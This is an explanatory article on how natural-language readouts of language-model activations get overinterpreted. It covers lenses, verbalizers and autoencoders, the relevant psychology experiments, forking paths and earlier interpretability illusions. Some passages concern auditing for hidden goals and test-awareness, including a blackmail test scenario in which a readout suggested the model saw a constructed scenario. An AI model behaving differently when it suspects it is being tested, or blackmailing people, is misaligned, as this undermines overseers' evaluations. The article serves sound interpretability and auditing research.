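# Overinterpretation of natural-language readouts of language model internals

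## What is a natural-language readout of a model's internal state?

A language model turns its input text into long lists of numbers, which it uses to compute its output. No person can make sense of these lists by looking at them. Since 2020, researchers have built tools that turn the lists into words, called a *natural-language readout*. Some tools print a ranking of single words, some answer a question, and the newest write whole paragraphs. People use readouts to look for things that a model's output does not show, such as a plan, a hidden goal or a suspicion that the current conversation is a test.

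A readout can be fluent but hard to check, because its content may come from the model's internal state, the text the model was processing, or the tool that wrote the readout. *Overinterpretation* means making a claim about the model that the readout and its controls do not support. How much a readout can support depends largely on how the tool produced it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 250,000 entries. For each token it keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

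next h = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector entering the layer and F is the layer's computation. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector works as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*. An *activation* is its value at one layer and one token position. Layers also copy information between positions, so the activation at one token can hold information about all the tokens before it.

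The 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the vector's contents change with depth. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to. By the last layer, it holds the model's prediction of the next token, which a single matrix multiplication can extract. The matrix used is the *unembedding matrix*, W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by W gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

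A *decoder* is any method that turns an activation into words. The *target model* is the model that the activations come from. The *analyst* is the person or language model that interprets those words.

### Lenses: lists of tokens

The oldest decoder is the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it had already reached the end of the model:

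logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The function norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before its output matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the formula amounts to setting the updates of all the remaining layers to zero. The method requires no training, so there is no second model that could add its own knowledge. Its weakness is that W is fitted to vectors in the format of the last layer, and middle layers may encode the same feature differently. On one sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

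Belrose and colleagues responded with the *tuned lens*, which uses a learned matrix and offset for each layer to translate the activation into the last layer's format. They trained these translators to match the model's final output as closely as possible, so a tuned lens learns to show what the model will predict. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to "skip ahead" to the result on prompts where the model works through an unspoken intermediate step.

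Their own refinement, the *Jacobian lens* or *J-lens*, measures the translation instead of learning it. Suppose someone nudges the activation at position t by a tiny amount. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and slightly shifts the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. The matrix that records how much each number in the final vector shifts per unit of nudge is the Jacobian, ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t). The researchers computed Jacobians on a thousand prompts resembling the model's pretraining text and averaged them into one matrix J per layer:

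J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the second formula reduces to the logit lens. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to voice a concept and the particular way it is using that concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts is meant to keep the first and remove the second. A word near the top of a J-lens readout is therefore one that this activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts. The definition is causal, but the effect is an average over other prompts and may not hold for the prompt at hand.

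Every lens prints single tokens, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in a document) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the analyst has to notice that the two belong together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three words are related. J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in the middle layers some lists contain top words that Anthropic's researchers could not make sense of.

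### Inserting an activation into a prompt

A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives an activation in its input and writes text about it. Two papers from 2024 showed that an ordinary model can do this with no extra training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set the procedure out in four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and record the activation at a chosen layer and position.
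2. Transform the activation if necessary, for instance to fit a different model. Often this step does nothing.
3. Start the verbalizer, which may be the target model itself, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder token.
4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholder's vector with the recorded activation and let the run continue. Whatever the verbalizer then writes is the readout.

The second prompt determines what kind of answer the verbalizer gives. It completes a fact if the prompt is "The capital of X is", where X is the placeholder, and describes an entity if the prompt is "Tell me facts about X". Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt of the latter kind to read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, and the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The framework also covers the lenses, since a logit lens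 is the case where the activation goes straight into the last layer.

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses almost the same method. Chen and colleagues placed the activation where a message would normally stand and asked the model to repeat or summarize that message, so the prompt presupposes that there is one. In most of their experiments, on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they filled five consecutive placeholders with the same activation at the third layer and started the model's reply with a phrase agreeing to summarize.

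Both papers saw that the text could contain more than the activation did. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the computation after the insertion can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the activation itself stored all of it. The example in *SelfIE* is a readout saying that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. Perhaps the activation encoded the whole statement. Perhaps it encoded only the mountain, and the rest followed because language models continue sentences. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues scored each word of a readout by a difference in probability:

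relevance of a word = P(word | prompt, text so far, activation) − P(word | prompt, text so far)

If "attraction" is just as likely to follow "Mount Everest is a popular tourist" without the activation, its score is near zero and the word gives no information about the target model.

### Verbalizers trained to answer questions

An untrained verbalizer has not learned to process a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the problem that supervised training addresses. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced such training under the name Latent Interpretation Tuning. The researchers prompt the target model to take on a known attribute, such as talking like a pirate. They record activations from the resulting conversation and pair them with a question and its answer, for example a question about the assistant's tone.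 They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the answer from the activations and the question. Another, proprietary language model wrote the prompts, questions and answers, so its account of what a given instruction does to a model was treated as correct.

*Activation oracles* extend the recipe to questions of any kind. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built prompts that name the layer, give one placeholder per activation and end with a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder they add the recorded activation v to the vector h that is already there, after scaling v to the same length:

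h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind was question-and-answer pairs from *LatentQA*. In some of these, the oracle receives activations only from the user's message, or from that message and the reply, and has to infer the instruction from its effect on those activations. The second kind came from seven existing classification datasets, which the researchers rephrased as yes-or-no questions. In the third kind, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 of the tokens before or after them.

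In all three kinds, the right answer follows from a text that the researchers have. None of the training answers reports a hidden belief of the target model, because nobody has a set of known hidden beliefs to train on. Auditing with oracles therefore depends on whether a skill learned from texts carries over to matters that no text records. Karvonen and colleagues found that it does in some cases, including facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that its input did not mention. But an oracle can also reach the right answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this confound text inversion.

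An auditor wants *privileged information*, meaning facts about the target model that its activations reveal but its input and output do not. In an example from Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), the target model reads a text about a person named Alice, and an analyst asks the verbalizer which country she comes from. If the activation encodes the country, the answer reports information from the target model. If it encodes only her name, the verbalizer can still answer using information stored in its own weights, and the analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the answer alone.

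### Natural language autoencoders

The *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, does not use questions or known answers. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* starts from the premise that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade a description of it directly. Instead, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain something about the activation.

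Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built both halves of the autoencoder from copies of the target model. The verbalizer, a full copy, receives a fixed instruction to describe a vector, with the activation inserted at a placeholder, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its vector at the last token into a reconstruction, ĥ. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this map has to convert the state of a model reading a description into an estimate of the state the target model was in.

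Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. For the verbalizer the researchers use reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE, in which h̄ is the average activation:

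FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Guessing the average activation every time gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect copy gives 1. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would leave. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that the published NLAs are validated by the same quantity they were trained on. This quantity measures distances between vectors, and it can rise whether or not the sentences in between are true.

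The loss also does not reward readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from two plain copies of the target model, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore gave both halves a *warm start*. They cut text snippets off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, with a focus on what that model must be "thinking about". Claude saw the text but not the activations. According to the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, they used about 500,000 snippets. The verbalizer then learned to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Their paper acknowledges that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the descriptions.

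The warm start alone, before the verbalizer receives any reward for reconstruction, gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which is about half of the 0.6 to 0.8 reached after joint training. To keep the verbalizer close to its warm-started version during joint training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of that version. They report that this preserves fluency. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers' text became garbled while the FVE went up.

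The fluency of an NLA readout comes from the warm start and the penalty. The Claude summaries had short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the readouts keep this format to the end of training. Reconstruction did not produce the confident, well-organized prose, so the prose is not a sign of accuracy, and many specific statements in the readouts are false. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it can also draw its own inferences from the activation's content and include them in the readout.

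| Decoder | Output | What training taught it to produce | Where outside knowledge can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Ranked tokens | Nothing, there is no training | Only through the analyst |
| Tuned lens | Ranked tokens | The target model's final prediction | Through the learned translator, which can run ahead of the layer it reads |
| J-lens | Ranked tokens | Nothing, J comes from the target model's own derivatives | Through the average over other contexts, and through the analyst |
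| Patchscopes, SelfIE | A short answer or description | Nothing beyond the verbalizer's usual training | Through the verbalizer's memory, its habit of continuing a sentence, and the prompt |
| LatentQA, activation oracles | An answer to a question | Answers that a text or another model supplied | Through the verbalizer's memory, the model that wrote the answers, and the wording of the question |
| NLA | Several short paragraphs | Claude's guesses, then text that allows reconstruction | Through the verbalizer's memory and inferences, and through Claude's guesses |

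### From a printed word to a belief

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a small example of how quickly a reader can infer a mind from a word. Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply," and it counted to five. Meanwhile, the J-lens readout listed "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the output, as well as "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" near the top. In the last few layers, these words gave way to the token the model was about to write. The researchers viewed the readout in a display with a separate list for each combination of layer and position, where the user can pin a word and follow its rank.

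A reader could take at least four different claims away from this display.

*The decoder printed this word.* "Halfway" ranked near the top at some layer and position. The readout alone establishes this, and anyone with the model and the matrix J can reproduce it. But softmax ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, even a random one, so some word always comes first.

*The activation carries this information.* "Halfway" is information about progress only if its rank depends on progress. Its rank should peak near "three" in a count to five and near "five" in a count to ten, and stay low when the model recites a list of no fixed length. A *null baseline*, the result of the same procedure when there is nothing to find, would show how often a word fits this well by chance. "Consciousness" may pass a similar test and still be of little use to the analyst, because it could simply reflect the presence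 of the word "introspect" in the prompt.

The same paper has some evidence at this level from a related task. When the researchers told a model to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the readout on a substantial fraction of trials. It almost never appeared without such an instruction, which is evidence against pure accident. But they also found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. "Consciousness" could therefore appear during a count to five because the model was carrying out an exercise in introspection, or only because the prompt mentioned one.

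An activation can contain information that no later layer uses, so a "halfway" readout doesn't establish that the model uses that information. The J-lens formula doesn't settle the question either, because it describes an average effect over other prompts. Removing the "halfway" direction from the activation on this prompt would settle it, by showing whether the count stops early, runs past five or continues unchanged. Anthropic ran interventions of this kind on other prompts. In one, swapping the "soccer" and "rugby" directions changed which sport the model named.

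*The model believes or intends something.* On this reading, Claude knows that it is half done, or is contemplating its own consciousness while it counts. A single use of a word's direction is not enough evidence for that. We would expect a belief to influence many different tasks and answers consistently, and we would have to rule out simpler explanations. For example, texts in which somebody tells an AI to introspect often go on to discuss thoughts and consciousness, so a system that has learned to predict text would have these words ready whether or not it examined itself. The paper's interpretation is that the model holds concepts in mind in response to the instruction while it carries out a separate task on the surface, and it takes no position on subjective experience. Establishing even that interpretation would require more than this one display, including at least a comparison with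 the same prompt without the words "and introspect deeply".

Overinterpretation is moving up these steps without the evidence each one needs. An overinterpreted conclusion may still be true. Claude may well keep track of how far it has counted, but someone who concludes this from one appearance of "halfway" has overinterpreted the readout.

A lens prints a word such as "consciousness" and the analyst has to supply the sentence around it, whereas a verbalizer writes the whole sentence, often as a claim of the fourth kind. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, an NLA readout contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This is phrased as a first-person belief, but as with "halfway", the evidence starts with the fact that a decoder printed it.

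## Why do people see meaning in noisy readouts?

A decoder produces far more words than anyone can report. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a model with 40 layers, a lens prints 2,000 ranked lists. An analyst who wants to know whether the model suspects a test will search them for words such as "test", "fake" or "trap" and ignore most of the output. This kind of search is easy to get wrong, and psychologists were using number puzzles and personality tests to study the mistakes involved decades before language models existed.

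### Looking only for confirmation

People show confirmation bias when they seek or interpret evidence in ways that favor a belief or hypothesis they already have (reviewed in Nickerson, *Confirmation Bias*, 1998). They usually do this without intending to, and they do it even when they have no stake in the answer.

In the best-known demonstration, described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four followed the rule, and the student announced that it was to add two each time. The rule was actually any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that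 goes up by two also increases, so the student could only have discovered the mistake by trying a different kind of set, such as 1, 2, 10, which follows the rule without going up by two.

Only six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong. Wason also compared the sets with the reasons students had written down. The ratio of sets that contradicted those reasons to sets that fitted them averaged 1.79 in the successful group and 0.24 in the unsuccessful group. After learning that their rule was wrong, three students announced the same rule again in different words.

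When the real cause of a readout is broader than an analyst's hypothesis, checking only cases that fit the hypothesis won't reveal the mistake. Suppose an analyst thinks that the word "danger" in a J-lens readout marks deception, checks ten prompts on which the model lies, and finds "danger" in all ten. If the word actually appears whenever a text involves conflict, and the lies all occur in conflicts, ten more prompts like these will give the same result. A prompt that involves conflict but no lying would distinguish the two explanations.

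According to Nickerson, the psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected to the puzzle because nobody can tell from a set of numbers alone why a student chose it. A student might pick 3, 5, 7 to confirm "goes up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants understood falsification and many did not. When someone tests an explanation of a readout, their motive matters less than the result, because a test that two explanations both pass gives no reason to prefer either one.

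This can be put as a ratio of probabilities, where D is the observation and H is the hypothesis:

likelihood ratio = P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

Suppose "test" appears in 90% of readouts when a model suspects it is being tested, and in 80% when it does not, because all the prompts contain exam-like wording. The word is then only 1.125 times as likely to appear when the model suspects a test, so an analyst who gave that hypothesis a 20% chance beforehand should raise it to 22% after seeing the word. But people often consider only the 90% and ignore the 80%, so they mistake the word for strong evidence.

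People with different expectations also see different things in the same material. In one experiment that Nickerson describes, two groups watched the same video of a child taking a test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthier background rated her abilities above grade level, and the other group rated them below. In another experiment, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed people drawings of human figures, each with two statements about the person who had drawn it. The Chapmans had paired the drawings and statements so that they were unrelated, but participants still saw the relationships they expected. An analyst scrolling through prompts and their readouts is doing much the same task.

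### Statements that fit anyone

A verbalizer's sentences can seem accurate because they would be accurate almost anywhere.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer had 39 psychology students fill in a personality questionnaire, and a week later gave each of them a personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Before learning this, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.26. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average they marked 10.2 of the 13 as true.

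Psychologists now call this the *Forer effect*. Forer called the statements "universally valid", meaning that they are true of the individual and of most other people. The experiment showed that a sketch can score 4.26 out of 5 without containing any information about the individual. It had no group with genuine individual sketches, so we don't know how much better an accurate sketch would have done.

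The students were more discerning about single statements than about the whole sketch. Of the 39, 38 accepted the line about self-criticism, but only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgments of specific statements. The students' approval also extended to the questionnaire that had supposedly produced the sketch. Even the most critical student, who accepted five statements and rated the sketch 2, rated the questionnaire 4.

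A verbalizer's sentence such as "the model is preparing a clear, structured answer" would fit most replies by a chat assistant. If it appears next to one striking detail, a reader may call the whole paragraph accurate and then trust the verbalizer on the next activation, where there is nothing to check its output against. Analysts are not in quite the same position as Forer's students, who were judging descriptions of themselves and may have enjoyed the attention. An analyst has no such motive but usually has the prompt at hand, and a long prompt contains many details that a vague sentence could match.

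### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether technical training protects people from overinterpretation. They studied data scientists and two common interpretability tools that chart how much each input feature, such as age or education, contributes to a model's predictions.

In the first part, researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four participants noticed that something was wrong there. One of the others saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average,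 participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Everyone had a tool, so we can't tell whether they would have found more or fewer problems without one, but their confidence was clearly too high for what they found.

The second part surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few in either group expressed suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and about two-thirds of all participants leaned toward deploying the model. One participant who saw a rearranged chart made up a story about an educated, married, full-time worker with a high income and wrote that it "makes actual sense".

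The scrambled charts made people less confident that the model itself was reasonable, and more experienced data scientists were less easily misled. The survey was also artificial, since participants received a $20 gift card, took about 44 minutes, and could not explore the model themselves as they would at work.

Of the experiments described here, the one by Kaur and colleagues is closest to interpretability research, but its participants were data scientists reading bar charts and plots. None of the experiments directly measured bias in researchers who read activation readouts, so the size of that bias is unknown. Researchers who built a decoder may know its failures well and be more careful than the data scientists were. But they often have a hypothesis they hope to confirm, and it is easier to build a story on a sentence in plain English than on a bar in a chart.

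### Choices made after seeing the output

Even an analyst with no preference for any answer can end up with a misleading result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how this happens in statistics. Let y be the data, T the result of a test, and φ all the choices that go into the analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. They distinguish four procedures. In the simplest, T(y), there is only one possible test and nothing to choose. The other three involve choices:

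- T(y; φ), where the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher does one analysis, but would have made different choices if the data had been different.
- T(y; φ_best(y)), where the researcher tries many analyses and reports the best one.

People who have not tried many analyses tend to assume they fixed their choices in advance. Gelman and Loken argue that they usually base those choices on the data, which, like trying many analyses, makes a striking result easy to get by chance. One of their examples is a study which found that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers had a theory about red and shades of red, and they combined the two colors. A difference only in pink would also have fitted the theory. The researchers could honestly say they had tested one hypothesis, but several patterns in the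 data would have counted as support for it.

Readouts offer at least as many choices. Take the analyst who wants to know whether a model suspects a test:

- *Layer.* If "test" appears at layer 20, the suspicion forms in the middle of the model. If it appears at layer 35, the suspicion arrives just in time to affect the answer.
- *Position.* The word could appear at the end of the user's message, at a suspicious name, or at a comma, and each place has a plausible explanation.
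- *Number of tokens.* If the top five words contain nothing relevant, the analyst can look at the top twenty.
- *Prompt.* The analyst can ask a verbalizer about "suspicion", "doubts" or "the situation".
- *Sample.* A verbalizer that samples its words will write a different text on every run, and the analyst also decides which conversations to examine.
- *Synonyms.* "Fake", "scenario", "exam", "trap" and "hypothetical" could all count as "test".

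A verbalizer's answer can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Li and colleagues asked a LatentQA verbalizer about activations from a text on New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. It answered with the New Zealand dollar when asked for the "monetary unit", but with the fifty-cent coin when asked for the "national currency". An analyst who already knows the right answer can easily see the first wording as the better question.

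### How often a fitting word appears by chance

A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the analyst reads the top ten words in each cell of the display, from a vocabulary of 100,000. If every word were equally likely to appear, a particular word would be in a given cell's list 0.01% of the time. With 20 words that would fit the hypothesis, the chance that a cell contains a fitting word is about 0.2%. In a grid of 40 layers by 50 positions, the analyst should then expect

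2,000 × 0.002 = 4 hits

and the chance of at least one hit, if the cells are independent, is

1 − 0.998^2000 ≈ 98%

So a readout with no relevant content will almost always contain something to report.

The cells are not really independent, because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives, and neighboring layers therefore tend to give similar lists. Suppose the 2,000 cells amount to only 200 independent ones, each repeated over a block of ten. The chance of at least one hit falls to

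1 − 0.998^200 ≈ 33%

This is still far too high for a hit to be good evidence. The average is still 4 hits per grid, but now two-thirds of the grids have none and the rest have about 12 each. An analyst who sees the same word in a dozen cells, at one position and across neighboring layers, will probably find this much more convincing than a single hit, even though in this example all the repeats come from one accident.

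Accepting more words as hits makes the problem worse. If five times as many words would fit, the chance of a hit in each cell rises from 0.2% to about 1%, and the chance of at least one hit among 200 independent cells rises to 87%. The 0.2% is an assumption. Real decoders print some words far more often than others, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, and measuring it requires a null baseline.

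*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so that it had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked, for many combinations of layer and direction in the activations, whether the values correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some combinations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers had deliberately left out the standard correction for making many comparisons, and they expect these weak correlations to disappear once it is applied, but someone reading words off a display normally applies no correction.

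Gelman and Loken point out that multiple comparisons are not a big problem when effects are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. If "test" appears in the readouts of 95 of 100 conversations that are tests and 2 of 100 similar conversations that are not, the analyst's freedom to choose a layer is unlikely to explain the difference. The risk of overinterpretation is greatest when the analyst has only one striking word from one conversation.

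### One task, scored in two ways

A scoring rule can also give a decoder many chances to be right. Li and colleagues used Patchscopes to read an athlete's sport from an activation, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the target model and the verbalizer. They report accuracy of 0.73 in one setting and 0.16 in another.

For the higher figure, an answer counted as correct if the correct sport appeared in the first 20 tokens of any of 32 outputs. Each output came from inserting the same activation, taken from one layer of the target model (the source layer), into a different one of the verbalizer's 32 layers. The figure is the average over source layers 1 to 15. The lower figure used only source layer 15 and one verbalizer layer, so there was only one output to check.

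The 0.73 and 0.16 results differ in both the source layers used and the number of outputs checked. Averaging over 15 source layers gives no extra chances of a hit, but it includes layers that may be easier or harder to read than layer 15. Counting a hit in any of 32 outputs does give extra chances. If the outputs were independent guesses, each would need to be right only 4% of the time for at least one to be right 73% of the time. The outputs are not independent, however. The source layers also changed, so the gap between the two results does not measure the effect of the extra chances alone. A comparison that isolated this effect would keep the source layer fixed and change only the number of target layers.

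The numbers are also unstable. Another table in the same paper gives 0.22 instead of 0.16 for what appears to be the same setting. When the researchers ran the 32-output version one job after another instead of in parallel, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.86.

They also tested how much extra attempts raise the score on a different dataset, in which invented people have randomly assigned favorite sports and board games. They asked an ordinary Llama model for each answer as many times as Patchscopes had outputs, without giving it any activations, and again counted any correct answer. It scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, while Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27. With a single attempt, a model without activations had scored 0.03 and 0.00. Most of what Patchscopes achieved on this dataset could therefore come from repeated guessing among a small number of common sports and games. The test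 doesn't show how much of the 0.73 comes from guessing, because real athletes' sports are not random.

Counting a hit in any target layer was the usual way to evaluate Patchscopes, not a rule chosen after seeing the results. It is a reasonable test of whether an activation can yield the answer at all. It misleads when the comparison method gets only one attempt, or when a reader takes 0.73 as the chance that a single readout is right. An auditor who does not know the answer has 32 outputs and no way to tell which is correct.

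### Exploration as a source of hypotheses

A researcher could reply that all this asks too much of early work. Nobody knows at the start which layer or word will matter, and an auditor who chooses both in advance can find only what she already suspects. Activations are worth reading because they may contain something unexpected. On this view, a good researcher should browse through thousands of lists and follow up whatever looks odd.

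Statisticians who worry about forking paths largely accept exploratory analysis. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) describes a workshop that used the phrase to mean the open-ended nature of exploration and discovery, setting aside its effect on p-values. Gelman and Loken say they have often thought of comparisons only after looking at their own data. They sympathize with researchers who admit that different data would have led to a different paper, since researchers should report what they found. But those researchers can no longer claim that their result would rarely occur by chance. Gelman and Loken regard the studies they criticize as exploratory, and object to the strong general claims made from them.

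An analyst can search readouts freely if she treats what she finds as a hypothesis and tests it on new material. Suppose she finds "test" at layer 20, at the last token of the user's message. She can write down the layer, the position and the list of words that count, and then check that one cell on a new prompt. In the example above, the chance of an accidental hit is then 0.2%, compared with a 98% chance of at least one in the free search. If the scoring is done by someone who doesn't know which conversations are tests, the analyst's expectations can't influence the count.

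A fresh prompt only helps her rule out chance. If "test" appears in that cell because all her prompts mention an exam, it will appear again on the next prompt that mentions one. She also needs prompts that mention an exam but give the model no reason for suspicion. If her hypothesis is right, the word should not appear in that cell for those prompts.

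## Has interpretability research been misled by chosen examples before?

Researchers drew conclusions about neural networks from striking examples years before they had tools that describe activations in sentences. The examples were mostly pictures, or lists of inputs that made one part of a network unusually active. Several groups have since tested such conclusions on inputs that were not chosen for being striking, and many failed.

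### 2020: Saliency maps and a sentiment neuron

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's decision. For example, highlighted ears in a photo of a cat would suggest that the network recognizes cats by their ears. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) reviewed evidence that such conclusions can be unreliable. Many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after researchers randomized the network's weights, and many maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and contains no information about the network. The maps looked right because outlines stand out to people anyway. In one experiment, seeing the maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and in another it helped only slightly.

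A second case concerned a single neuron, which is one number inside a network that takes a new value for each input. In 2017 researchers found a neuron in a text model whose value tracked sentiment, and it became a well-known example of a network learning a human concept. Two years later, others switched the neuron off and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so it hardly depended on that neuron.

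Leavitt and Morcos thought that researchers trusted their intuition too much and rarely stated what would prove them wrong. They warned that inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can work as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases. They advised researchers to keep their intuitions but turn them into predictions. For example, the claim that neurons selective for a feature are "the foundation" of a network is too vague to refute, but more specific versions can be tested. If the network relies on single neurons selective for curves, switching them off should make it worse at recognizing round objects, and switching off the most selective ones should do the most damage. If it spreads the feature over many neurons instead, removing the shared direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

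By then, other researchers had developed better saliency methods and ways to check them. Some of the new methods also had serious limitations.

### 2021: One neuron, three meanings

The clearest demonstration with text came from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They used a common method for finding out what a neuron represents, in which researchers run many sentences through the model, sort them by the neuron's value and look for a pattern in the top ten. They applied it to the final layer of BERT, which summarizes each sentence as a list of 768 numbers.

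The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. In a collection of Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who looked only at the Quora questions would have called it a neuron for song titles.

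To find out how common this was, the researchers used four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. They judged sets of ten sentences, with two of six annotators assigned to each set. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it was the top ten for something or a random draw.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
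| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns were far more common in the top tens than in random sentences, so they were real. But a random mixture of neurons produced them as often as a single neuron did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Counting each judgment separately, annotators saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets (last row), so someone working alone could be misled.

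Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each collection covers only a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together. Sorting by a neuron picks the sentences farthest out in one direction, and these often share a topic, whether or not the direction has anything to do with it. In another collection, the farthest sentences are in a different part of the space and share a different topic. Third, some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

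The study did find some consistent patterns in BERT, so it did not show that the model's directions are meaningless. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words that the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The researchers advised testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

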